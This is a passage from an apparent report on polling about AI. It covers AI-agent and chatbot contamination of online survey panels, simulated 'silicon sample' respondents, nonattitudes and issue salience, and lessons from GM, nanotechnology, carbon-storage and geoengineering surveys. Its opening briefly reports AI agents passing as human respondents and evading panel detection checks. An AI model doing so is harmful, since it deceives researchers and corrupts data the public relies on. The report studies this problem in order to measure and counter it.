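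Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey, not that many do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that an agent working inside a real panel would also need a believable account history and would have to evade the panel company's checks across many surveys. PNAS rejected their reply. One author works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction between what agents can do and how often they do it is fair.

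Two later studies tried to count AI-written answers. The first, funded by Prolific and described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outsiders couldn't check the result because Prolific hadn't released its detection tool. In the second, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave their detection tests to 211 people in person to find out how often humans fail them. Of these people, 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests. Across seven online platforms, the rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, not significantly higher than the in-person rate, to 41% on Mechanical Turk. The platform samples were small, at 76 to 205 responses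 each, and some failures may have come from people pasting in text. Still, in both studies the problem varied greatly between platforms and was worst on Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers in the summer of 2026.

Polls about AI may be especially vulnerable to responses written with AI. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. The average rating was 2.47 among responses that failed the tests for AI use and 1.04 among those that passed. On Mechanical Turk, removing the suspect responses lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22, close to the rating from people surveyed in person. Whether the suspect responses came from AI agents or from people relying on chatbots, they made respondents look more accepting of AI.

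People who use chatbots to write their answers are harder to catch, and they affect open-ended questions most. In an experiment about drones and privacy, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that AI-written answers covered a median of four themes, compared with one in human answers, and were more alike. Requests to delete personal data appeared in 30% of the human answers and 11% of the AI-written ones. A researcher who asked people what worries them about AI could easily mistake a chatbot's list of concerns for the respondent's considered judgement.

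Panel companies have responded mainly with identity checks, which Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) presents as the solution. Westwood also wants panels to verify that participants are real people, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). Zhang and colleagues add that researchers should keep changing their tests, because the designer of the one agent that was never caught knew the tests in advance.

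Probability panels give people little financial reason to cheat. Pew calculates that someone running five fake accounts, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could make $30,000 a month from opt-in panels. A member of Pew's own panel has only one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month, so they could make about $22.

### Silicon sampling

Some researchers deliberately use AI in place of respondents. This method, called silicon sampling, produced the synthetic samples that Smith found unreliable. A researcher writes a short profile of a person, adds a survey question with its answer options, and asks a language model to answer as that person would. The researcher repeats this for thousands of profiles and tallies the answers. One profile in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) describes a 43-year-old black man who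 is slightly liberal, politically independent and doesn't attend church. The question that follows is whether the government should spend more on helping people pay for health insurance.

Early attempts to simulate survey answers with AI models were encouraging. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in an American election survey, and its answers correlated with theirs at 0.90 to 0.94. Later tests are more mixed. Chapala and colleagues found that models drift towards socially approved answers. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) compared simulated answers with a Chilean probability survey and found accuracy above 90% on questions about trust, but accuracy varied widely between questions.

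D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) report the test most directly relevant to AI in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*. They gave four models the profiles of more than 10,000 Europeans who had answered a 2024 survey about AI at work, then compared the real and simulated answers on a four-point scale. On general attitudes to AI, three of the models came within 0.07 points of the human average. On specific workplace uses, such as monitoring staff or dismissing them automatically, all four were too negative, by 0.26 to 0.69 points. The models usually ranked age and education groups in the right order but often exaggerated the differences between them. Correlations between individuals' real and simulated answers were only 0.29 to 0.40.

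A simulation can also get every percentage right and still invent the wrong people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point in space and calculated

coverage gap = distance from humans to the nearest simulated respondent / distance from humans to the nearest other human

They took both distances at the 95th percentile, to focus on the people whom the simulation represents worst. A score of 1 means that the simulated sample is as good as a second human sample, and higher scores are worse. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37 on two US surveys. A crude method that drew each answer separately from the human percentages, ignoring how answers are related, scored 1.16 and 1.25. The crude method had the advantage of access to the human results, and some stronger models matched or beat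 it. But a standard statistical model of how answers go together did better than every language model they tried. This matters for surveys about AI because many people both use AI and worry about it, and a silicon sample could reproduce the share who use it and the share who worry but get the share who do both wrong.

Opinion about AI is also hard to simulate because it changes quickly, while a model learns from text written before its training ended. Between 2023 and 2026, Americans under 30 overtook those aged 50 to 64 in Pew's measure of concern. A model that had learned the older pattern would get that age gap backwards, and only a new survey of humans would reveal the mistake. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for AAPOR, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) warn against using simulated answers to infer changes over time without strong evidence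 from human data. They also note that companies update their models without notice, so a simulated trend might reflect a change in the model rather than in the public.

Simulation is easiest to justify for testing a questionnaire before people answer it. The AAPOR task force describes researchers using simulated respondents to find ambiguous wording, faulty routing between questions and excessive length. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues also consider questionnaire development a suitable use. The simulated percentages don't need to be right for this purpose, because the researcher discards them. A pollster would still have to try the questions on people, since a model can't show what members of the public picture when they read "superintelligence".

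## Do people have settled views on AI?

Even an attentive person in a well-drawn sample may have no opinion on the question. Survey researchers call an answer from someone who had no opinion before being asked a *nonattitude*. It looks like any other answer on a questionnaire, and pollsters count it the same way. The problem is likely to be worse for transformative AI than for taxes or schools, because a respondent may never have been asked before whether companies should build superintelligence.

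People answer such questions because they assume that the interviewer is asking about something real and because they don't want to look ignorant. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which the researchers had made up. A third of respondents gave a firm opinion, according to *Vanity Fair*, a 2019 University of Cincinnati news item, and Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions". When interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion on the act, only about one in ten went on to give one. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found a similar drop with two real bills that hardly anyone had heard of.

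*Fictitious issues revisited* found that people who answer these questions guess what the question probably means and then answer according to their party loyalties and whatever is in the news. People who say they are interested in politics are more likely to give a pseudo-opinion, especially if the interviewer has just asked about their interest, perhaps because it is awkward to claim an interest and then admit to knowing nothing. People who know more about politics are somewhat less likely to give one.

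### Converse and the coin-tossers

Pollsters can test whether people have opinions on real issues by interviewing them repeatedly, but not by asking about invented laws. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964) used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

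Converse suggested that some people have a fixed opinion and the rest answer as if they were tossing a coin. If s is the share with a fixed opinion, then

share taking the same side twice = s + (1 − s) / 2

Thirteen in twenty is 0.65, so s is 0.30. On this simple model, 70% of the people who answered had no real opinion.

Converse found further evidence in the timing of the changes. If people were gradually changing their minds, their 1956 answers should have predicted their 1958 answers better than their 1960 ones. But on one statement, that the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the 1956 answers predicted both about equally well. Random answering would produce that pattern, because random answers are no harder to predict after four years than after two. Other questions fit the model less well.

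Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions could cause much of this instability. Someone might have believed throughout that the government should run power stations and stay out of housing. Neither "agree" nor "disagree" fits that view, so the person could easily have given a different answer each time. Achen treated each answer as a true opinion plus random error, which gives

correlation between two interviews = reliability of the question × stability of the true opinion

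With three interviews, and a question that is equally reliable each time, a researcher can work out the reliability:

reliability = (correlation of 1st and 2nd × correlation of 2nd and 3rd) / correlation of 1st and 3rd

If all three correlations are 0.30, the reliability is 0.30 × 0.30 / 0.30 = 0.30 and the stability is 0.30 / 0.30 = 1. By Achen's reasoning, nobody's opinion changed in four years and the question measured those opinions badly. Converse's model predicts the same correlations if 30% of people hold fixed opinions and 70% answer at random.

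To choose between the two explanations, researchers have to look at who gives unstable answers. If nonattitudes cause the instability, people who know and care little about politics should be much less consistent than everyone else. Achen found only small differences, which suggested that the questions were the cause. Later researchers found larger differences, so both explanations are probably partly right.

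### Answering from whatever comes to mind

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a third explanation in 1992. They argued that most people have many considerations about an issue, often conflicting ones, rather than one fixed opinion, and that they answer an interviewer's question based on the few they think of at that moment. Recent news and earlier questions in the survey can affect which ones come to mind.

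Suppose that someone has ten thoughts about AI, of which six are unfavourable and four favourable, and answers each time from whichever one comes up first. The chance of giving the same answer twice is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

That is barely better than chance, even though the person has thought about AI and leans against it. In interviews from 1987, Zaller and Feldman found that people who mentioned reasons on both sides of an issue were more likely to change their answer a month later. Their account would also explain why approval of AI drops by about 10 points when a question is about society rather than the individual, since the two questions bring different considerations to mind.

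Even if Zaller and Feldman are right, a poll can be informative, because individual variation partly cancels out and the overall result shows which way people lean. That result will move, though, when a campaign or a news story gives people new things to think about. In a later reassessment of his book, Zaller stood by the core of the theory but thought he had underestimated opinions that political leaders can't easily shape and that people may struggle to put into words. Unease about AI could be one such opinion, since a person may stubbornly resist the technology and still give erratic answers about licensing rules.

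### How stable and how sure are views on AI?

The best available test of whether people give the same answers about AI months later comes from two Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys on AI's impact, taken about four months apart. Answers to the two correlated at 0.64, which is higher than Converse found for most policy questions. But the comparison makes views on AI look relatively more stable than they are, because Converse's interviews were two years apart and a general impression is easier to repeat than a position on a policy. Two interviews are also too few to separate real changes of mind from measurement error. A third round would allow Achen's calculation, and repeating a question about a specific proposal, such as a ban on superintelligence, would be more useful than repeating one about general impressions.

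The share of people who choose "not sure" when a pollster offers it is another sign of how settled their views are. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Pew often includes this option in questions about AI, and that about 20% choose it on some questions. When Pew asked whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, a third of the public wasn't sure, while 43% expected harm and 24% expected benefit. Among AI experts, 91% expected either harm or benefit. Yam compares the unsure third to undecided voters, whose views may change with events. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic-leaning polling firm, found that 29% were unsure about AI's long-term effect on society.

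People are much surer about some AI questions than others. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September 2026 online poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 29% were unsure whether they approved of President Trump's handling of AI policy, compared with 2% for his performance overall. Yet only 11% were unsure whether they would put safety or innovation first, and 76% chose safety. This could mean that most people have a settled view on safety, or that "safety" is an easy word to choose, since few people would say they want unsafe AI.

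Some answers in the same poll look like pseudo-opinions. Among Democrats, 34% didn't know whether Trump cared more about innovation or safety in AI, but only 10% were unsure whether they approved of his AI policy. So at least 24% of Democrats judged the policy without knowing its main priority. They may have had other grounds, such as a decision they disliked, but many probably relied on their opinion of Trump, much as respondents in the fictitious-issue experiments relied on party loyalty. Republicans had a harder time doing this, since 42% were unsure about the AI policy even though almost none were unsure about Trump's overall performance.

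### How often people think of AI unprompted

Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds and how much it weighs in their political choices. People can have settled views on an issue with low salience. Nearly everyone has a settled view on drink-driving, for example, though hardly anyone would name it as the country's main problem. But people who seldom think about AI are less likely to have worked out what they want done about it.

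Each month, Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Gallup (2026) found that 1% mentioned the advance of computers or technology in April 2026, and fewer than 0.5% did in every other month from January to July. The longer series in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows no later rise above 1%. In December 2025, a poll by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC let people name five problems for the government to work on, and AI still didn't make the top ten (AP-NORC, 2025). These counts may be slightly too low, because someone who fears losing work to AI might say "jobs".

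Giving people a list of issues to choose from changes the results a great deal. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026) asked which one issue people most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. Half the sample answered in their own words, and 27% gave no answer or didn't know. The other half chose from a list, and only 2% gave no answer. The share choosing health care was 4% without the list and 19% with it. AI wasn't on the list, so the experiment can't show how much listing it would have raised its share, but other polls give some idea.

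| Survey, 2026 | What respondents did | AI | Leading issue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center, July | Named one issue in their own words | 2%, including technology | Economy, 27% |
| Echelon Insights, June | Picked the two biggest issues from a list | 4% | Cost of living, 46% |
| AP-NORC, October | Said which issues were among the most important to their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |

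The middle row comes from Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus* (2026), and the last row comes from EconoTimes' report *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). AI scores far higher in the October poll because respondents could call many issues important without having to choose between them. The 35% is therefore a poor guide to how many people would base their vote on AI.

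Comparisons with other issues can mislead too. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion, but each of those three scored 1% or less in Gallup's July survey.

### Why a large majority can have little effect

In September 2026, 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they supported independent safety standards for AI even if these slowed development, according to EconoTimes. A politician could ignore that majority at little cost if hardly anyone votes on the issue. Suppose that 80% of voters support a safety law but only 2% of those supporters would change their vote over it, while 10% of the opponents would:

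votes gained by backing the law: 0.80 × 0.02 = 1.6%

votes lost by backing the law: 0.20 × 0.10 = 2.0%

A candidate who sided with four-fifths of the public would lose votes. Politicians also act on what they believe voters care about. In spring 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues.

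Low salience also gives the parties less reason to take clear positions, which makes it harder for voters to reward or punish them. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, report that 51% of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest share among twelve issues. The next highest was 33%, for the budget deficit.

Some evidence suggests that AI's salience was rising. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues, but its importance had increased more than any other issue's over the previous year. In October, 30% of registered voters told Gallup that data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote. That is a substantial share for a subject few people discussed a few years earlier, although *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) gives 50% for both the economy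 and health care. Data centres also raise local worries about electricity and land, so concern about them isn't always concern about AI. The open-ended questions show no comparable increase. More people seem to consider AI important when a pollster mentions it, but few yet think of it first.

### How to detect a nonattitude

The easiest check is a filter question, which pollsters use to find out whether people have an opinion before asking what it is. A pollster can give the filter to a random half of the sample and compare the results with the other half. If support for banning superintelligence were 60% without the filter and 25% with it, much of the unfiltered support would have come from people with no firm view. However, filters can remove too many people, because some who have a real but vague leaning will say they have no opinion. Asking about an invented AI law as well would help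 show how readily people in the sample give opinions on something that doesn't exist.

Re-interviewing people tests whether their answers last. Three rounds are much better than two, for the reason Achen's formula gives. Researchers should report how many individuals changed sides as well as the national totals. Early surveys on carbon storage encountered this kind of instability.

Interviewers can use counter-arguments to test whether people keep their answers when challenged. They might tell a supporter of a pause in AI development that it could delay new medicines, then ask the question again. Opponents of a pause would hear an argument about safety. A good argument ought to persuade some people, so changing one's mind isn't proof of a nonattitude. But if large numbers on both sides switch after a single sentence, the first result is weak evidence of what the public would support during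 a real political fight.

Pollsters can also ask how certain people are and how much the issue matters to them. *Belief Systems Today*, a review of the research that followed Converse, argues that attitudes held with conviction deserve at least as much attention as nonattitudes. Support of 60% for a law means something quite different if 40% of respondents feel strongly about it than if 5% do. Respondents can easily call any issue important, so it is better to ask them to rank AI against other issues, or to ask whether AI would make them vote against a candidate they otherwise liked.

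## What did earlier technologies teach about measuring opinion?

Since the 1990s, researchers have asked the public about genetically modified (GM) food, nanotechnology, carbon storage and geoengineering, often before most people had thought much about the subject. They ran into many of the problems that now affect surveys about AI, and in a few cases they designed methods to avoid them.

### Genetically modified food and the people who turn up

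British shops began selling GM tomato paste in the mid-1990s without much controversy, according to the Open University's *The GM Nation? debate*. By the end of the decade, retailers had withdrawn it and protesters were trying to destroy trial crops. The "mad cow" crisis had also damaged public trust in official assurances about food. In the summer of 2003, the government sponsored a six-week national debate, GM Nation?, before deciding whether to allow GM crops to be grown commercially.

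*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes how the public debate on GM worked. An independent Steering Board began with nine small workshops, eight of them made up of people with no involvement in the issue, so that ordinary concerns would shape the questions. Anyone could then take part in the main debate by attending a public meeting or filling in a questionnaire on paper or online. An estimated 20,000 people went to the meetings, and the Board received about 36,500 questionnaires. Separately, the Board recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the population into ten discussion groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and between meetings the members looked into GM for themselves and kept diaries.

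The people who returned questionnaires were overwhelmingly hostile to GM crops. In the official findings, reprinted by the campaign site GMWatch in *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), 54% of respondents never wanted GM crops grown in the United Kingdom, and 2% would accept them in any circumstances. Only 8% were happy with the idea of eating GM food. The 54% comes from a random sample of 2,045 questionnaires, so its margin of error is about 2 points, but that margin applies only to the people who replied.

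Opponents had more reason to take part. In *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, Coghlan (2003) reported for New Scientist that observers at the meetings counted five opponents for every supporter or neutral person. Groups such as the National Federation of Women's Institutes had urged their members to attend. The biotechnology industry claimed that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the questionnaires. According to the journalist Michael McCarthy, the debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected this claim. The Steering Board had checked a random sample of 200 questionnaires for copied answers and found three people who had reproduced the same list of questions. The check would have missed replies that campaigners had encouraged people to write in their own words, but it makes the industry's figure hard to believe.

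The sample could be badly skewed without any orchestration, because people with strong views are more willing to spend an evening at a meeting. Most respondents weren't veterans of the controversy either. Sixty-nine percent had never been to a meeting about GM before the debate, and their answers didn't differ significantly from those of people who had. Demographic checks did little to reveal the problem. Women made up 54% of respondents, compared with 51% of the population. Young people were underrepresented and the South West of England was heavily overrepresented, but every group of respondents was broadly negative, so weighting by age or region would have changed little.

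To find out how far these people differed from the public, the evaluators commissioned a survey that reused the debate's attitude questions. The polling company MORI interviewed a quota sample of 1,363 Britons at home. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36% were opposed to GM food in general, 13% were in favour and 39% were neither, while 56% agreed that they had "mixed feelings".

The two samples agreed about the risks much more than about the benefits. Among the self-selected people who filled in the debate's questionnaire, 93% thought that not enough was known about the long-term effects on health, as did 85% of the people MORI interviewed. But only 13% of the questionnaire respondents thought that GM crops could benefit developing countries, compared with 56% of MORI's interviewees. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*,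 concluded that British opinion was fragmented, with much ambivalence as well as outright opposition. They recommended that any public debate meant to measure wider attitudes should include a representative survey.

The survey's own figure for opposition needs care too, because MORI got quite different results within the same year.

| MORI survey | Support | Neither | Oppose | Don't know or not stated |
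| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 1996 | 31% | 16% | 50% | 3% |
| June 1998 | 22% | 15% | 58% | 5% |
| February 2003 | 14% | 25% | 56% | 5% |
| June 2003 | 14% | 33% | 46% | 7% |
| July–September 2003 | 13% | 39% | 36% | 11% |

The wording changed slightly after 1998, but the three surveys in 2003 used the same question. Opposition fell by 20 points in about six months while support hardly moved. Some people may have softened their views, or the last survey's questionnaire may have affected its result. Before answering the question about support, respondents named the first three things that GM food brought to mind and said whether each was good or bad. That could have reminded people of considerations on both sides and moved them from "oppose" to "neither".

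The choice of verb also mattered. In the last survey, 13% supported GM food, but about twice as many (27%) called it acceptable to them personally. About 40% called it unacceptable, close to the share who opposed it. A question about support could therefore easily mislead someone who wants to know whether the public would tolerate a technology.

The views of the 77 recruited people fell between those of the two larger samples. At first they were less certain than the people who had volunteered their views, and more willing to see benefits. After two weeks studying the subject, they were more worried about the risks but also more convinced of certain benefits, such as medical ones. They wanted delay, more testing and firm regulation, but unlike many who had come to the open meetings, they did not oppose GM unconditionally. The Steering Board concluded that the more people engage with GM, "the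 harder their attitudes and more intense their concerns".

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Even if the 77 had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been about 11 points. No comparable group went without the two weeks of research, so news coverage in that fortnight could explain some of the change. What participants read also mattered, and the Steering Board acknowledged that most had relied on second-hand accounts of research, often from interested parties. In a letter to Nature, Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend disputed the Board's use of these groups as a "control" for the open debate. The organisers replied that the groups' main value was to show how opinions developed, which seems a fairer description of what 77 people can contribute.

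The open debate was still useful evidence. Nick Pidgeon, who directed the evaluators' research consortium, said that the survey broadly mirrored several of the debate's conclusions, including widespread concern about risks and a desire for independent regulation, which 79% of the public wanted. He thought that outright opposition was probably lower than many of the debate's findings indicated, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). The meetings were good for discovering what worried people, but not for estimating how many people were worried. The same is true of the British government's consultation on AI and copyright.

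### Nanotechnology and the effects of information

Research on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, showed that giving people information can change their opinions in less predictable ways than expected by those who advocated it as a remedy for ill-informed opinions.

Few people knew what nanotechnology was when pollsters began asking about it. In a January 2004 survey of 1,005 people in Britain, only 19% could give any definition (Pidgeon 2004, in *Perceptions and Public Policy*). Of those who could, 68% expected it to improve life over the next 20 years and 4% expected it to make things worse. American polls also found that people who said they knew about nanotechnology liked it more. Many commentators inferred that the rest of the public would come to like it as they learned about it, an idea known as the familiarity hypothesis.

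The inference holds only if the informed minority resembles the uninformed majority in every other way. People who take an interest in a new technology early may tend to like new technologies. If so, the majority wouldn't come to share their opinion just by learning what they know.

Dan Kahan and colleagues tested the hypothesis in an experiment with about 1,850 participants, published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2009 and described in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*. They gave one group no information about nanotechnology and another group balanced information about its risks and benefits. They also measured each person's cultural outlook on two scales, one from hierarchical (comfortable with differences in rank and authority) to egalitarian, and the other from individualist (believing people should look after themselves)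 to communitarian.

Balanced information about nanotechnology didn't make people more favourable to it on the whole. Compared with similar people who had received no information, hierarchical and individualist participants were more likely to think that the benefits outweighed the risks, and egalitarian and communitarian participants were more likely to think the reverse. Kahan and colleagues also found that hierarchical and individualist people were much more likely to be familiar with nanotechnology already. That would explain why earlier polls had linked knowledge to approval, even if the knowledge hadn't caused it.

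A study that reported only the overall average could miss such a division. Suppose that half the public is individualist and half egalitarian, and that 50% of each half favours a technology. After reading balanced material, 70% of the individualists and 30% of the egalitarians are in favour:

before: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 50% = 50%

after: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%

Someone who saw only the two totals would conclude that the information had no effect. Anyone who informs people before measuring their opinions should therefore report how opinions changed within different groups. The choice of groups matters too, because a breakdown by age and sex could miss a division by cultural outlook.

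Kahan's experiment shows that balanced information needn't produce agreement, but it doesn't show that informed opinion is only prejudice with better arguments. Participants read a short text alone, without a chance to ask questions or hear from someone who disagreed. People with different values can also reasonably reach different conclusions from the same facts. Someone who cares most about economic freedom, for example, should probably weigh an uncertain chemical hazard differently from someone who cares most about protecting vulnerable people.

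In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions about Emergent Technologies*, James Druckman and Toby Bolsen describe experiments on GM food and carbon nanotubes (tiny cylinders of carbon) that compared arguments with and without factual information to see what the facts added. A frame here is an argument that draws attention to one consideration, such as cheaper energy or a possible danger to health. A supporting fact might be a measured improvement in solar cells or the result of an animal test.

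Adding facts to the frames did little to increase their effect on opinion, and factual information did not affect opinions more than people's values and other background factors did. On this evidence, a claim that nanotubes could harm health would worry people about as much without a study behind it as with one. Researchers who write briefing material for a survey tend to check the accuracy of every sentence, but readers may respond mainly to the subjects it raises. Briefing material could be accurate throughout and still push opinion in one direction by spending four paragraphs on medicine and one on safety.

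Druckman and Bolsen also followed opinions over time, and found that people who had formed an initial view interpreted later information in light of that view. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. For example, a study of nanotubes with mixed results may reassure someone who first heard of them as a source of clean energy, but alarm someone who first heard about a health risk. Two people could therefore disagree more after reading the same material.

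Researchers can deal with part of this problem by randomising whether participants hear the arguments for or against first. If the order changes the final answers, the result depends partly on the presentation. But researchers can't randomise what people heard before the study. That matters little when almost nobody has heard of the technology, and much more once it has been in the news for years.

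### Carbon storage and the Information-Choice Questionnaire

Carbon capture and storage (CCS) means trapping carbon dioxide from power stations or factories and burying it underground. In the early 2000s, the Netherlands was considering using CCS on a large scale. Researchers at Leiden University wanted to know whether the public would accept it, but most people did not know what it was.

They answered questions about it anyway, for the same reasons people give opinions on invented laws, but their answers could change within minutes. In *Public perceptions and preferences regarding large scale implementation*, de Best-Waldhober and Daamen (2006) called such answers "uninformed pseudo-opinions". A later Dutch report, *Informed public opinions on CO2 mitigation options in the Netherlands*, explains that they were of little use to policymakers because, if they are unstable and easily changed,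 they can't predict what people will think once a real project has made the subject familiar.

The researchers therefore used a four-step Information-Choice Questionnaire, which informs people and helps them reach a decision before recording their opinion.

1. The researchers present a policy problem and several options for solving it. Respondents then have to compare alternatives, as a government would, instead of saying whether they like one technology in isolation.
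2. Experts provide the information about each option's consequences that they consider necessary for a well-informed choice. The researchers put it into language that someone without training can follow.
3. Respondents go through the consequences one at a time. They judge whether each is an advantage or a disadvantage, and how large.
4. Only then do respondents evaluate the options as a whole and choose between them.

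The third step is what distinguishes the method from a survey with a leaflet attached. A reader can skim a leaflet and keep whatever impression came first, but a respondent who has to rate every consequence must at least consider each one. The ratings also leave a record of why people chose as they did. Suppose that a respondent rates consequences from −10 to +10 and gives two options these scores:

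storage under land: lower emissions +8, higher bills −4, risk of a leak −6; total = −2

storage under the sea: lower emissions +8, higher bills −6, risk of a leak −1; total = +1

Going by the totals, this person should prefer storage under the sea. If they choose storage under land instead, they may care more about bills than their ratings showed, or they may have stopped paying attention. A few mismatches are natural, since a person's priorities needn't add up exactly. But if a large part of the sample made choices unrelated to their ratings, those choices would hardly count as considered judgements.

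The main Dutch study used this questionnaire to ask a representative sample of 995 people about six kinds of CCS. Another 327 people received a traditional questionnaire without the information, according to *Informed and uninformed public opinions on CO2-capture and storage technologies*. De Best-Waldhober, Daamen and Faaij (2009) reported in *Informed Public Opinions on CO2-Capture and Storage Technologies* that the informed respondents seemed likely to accept large-scale use of all six. Acceptance is weaker than enthusiasm, as the GM survey had shown, but it is closer to what a government needs to know before it commits itself.

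However, experts decide which consequences appear, so any they leave out can't affect the ratings. Respondents might care about who profits from a storage site or whether they trust the company running it, while the experts list costs, emissions and accident risks. Respondents also read alone, so they can't ask about what the experts overlooked.

General acceptance in an informed national sample may also be a poor guide to how people react to a project near their homes. In 2010 the Dutch government abandoned a plan to store carbon dioxide beneath the town of Barendrecht after strong local opposition. This doesn't refute the survey, which asked about national options. Residents of Barendrecht would have borne the risk while the whole country shared the benefit, and they got their information from a heated public dispute instead of a balanced questionnaire.

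Other Dutch research suggests that such a questionnaire is a poor way to win people over. Brunsting, de Best-Waldhober and Terwel (2013), in *I reject your reality and substitute my own!*, compared people's scores on a test of knowledge about CCS with their attitudes to it, and concluded that more knowledge hardly improves attitudes. They also examined perceptions that can't be true or false, such as whether storage seems a sensible way to deal with climate change. A person can answer every factual question correctly and still think storage is the wrong kind of solution.

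The Dutch respondents broadly accepted CCS, whereas Kahan and colleagues found people divided over nanotechnology. These results may be compatible, because most people can find a technology acceptable while differing sharply about how good it is. The difference in method could also have affected the results. Kahan's participants drew their own conclusions from a short description, while the Dutch respondents had to judge every consequence. Judging each one might reduce the influence of a first impression, but people with strong feelings can still choose ratings that fit them. An experiment that randomly assigned people to one format or the other, and measured their cultural outlook beforehand, would show which explanation is better.

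### Geoengineering and the framing of a discussion

Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate to counteract global warming. Some proposals would remove carbon dioxide from the air. Others, known as solar radiation management, would reflect a little sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Hardly anyone outside research had heard of these proposals when the first public studies began, so participants got most of what they knew about them from the researchers' descriptions.

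Advocates and journalists often compare geoengineering to natural processes, as when they call machines that absorb carbon dioxide "artificial trees". In an online experiment with members of the British public, Corner and Pidgeon (2014), in *Like artificial trees?*, found that people who read a description that used such comparisons were more likely to support geoengineering as a response to climate change. This is a framing effect, because the technologies were the same in either case.

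A description can still sway respondents after the comparison is removed. "Artificial trees" makes a machine sound harmless, while "industrial air-processing units" would make it sound like a factory, and both phrases are accurate up to a point. Any description a pollster chooses will influence the answers to some extent, but a split-ballot experiment can at least measure that influence. If support is 45% under one reasonable description and 60% under another, reporting that range is more honest than picking either figure.

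Organisers of a group discussion frame a technology not only by how they describe it, but also by choosing which alternatives participants compare it with, which experts speak and what kind of conclusion the group should reach. A group that considers only different kinds of geoengineering has to prefer one of them or reject them all. If the list also includes cuts in fossil fuel use, participants can favour acting on climate change without favouring geoengineering. Much of the early research on public attitudes to geoengineering used the narrower comparison.

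*Living the Global Social Experiment*, by Phil Macnaghten and Bronislaw Szerszynski, gave more room to the social and political side of solar radiation management. In its focus groups, people discussed what kind of world the technology might bring about. One exchange was about whether anyone could test it in a laboratory. "We're the lab rats," one participant said, as the group realised that a full test would have to take place in the real atmosphere, with themselves and their children in it.

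Participants in earlier public dialogues wanted more scientific research on solar radiation management and an international system to govern it, according to Global Policy's *Living the Global Social Experiment of Geoengineering*. A research funder could reasonably take that as permission to proceed, but would find much less encouragement in the focus groups. The difference may well come from the framing. Participants will naturally ask for more investigation when scientists introduce a technology as an uncertain idea that needs investigating. If a moderator instead invites them to imagine living with it, they are more likely to ask who would be in charge and whether anyone could stop it.

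But these studies used different people at different times, and nobody randomly assigned participants to one style of discussion or the other. The conclusions also don't strictly contradict each other, since a person can want scientists to study something because the thought of anyone using it is frightening.

In three workshops about geoengineering experiments, Rob Bellamy and colleagues deliberately varied the form of the discussion, using majoritarian, consensual and individualistic deliberation (Bellamy 2017, *Public perceptions of geoengineering research governance*). A majoritarian group settles a question by majority, a consensual group looks for a position that everyone can accept, and an individualistic group leaves each member to reach a separate judgement. These rules can produce different conclusions from identical opinions. If seven people in a group of ten want to allow an outdoor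 experiment and three strongly object, a vote will approve it, a search for consensus will probably attach conditions, and individual judgements will show a divided group.

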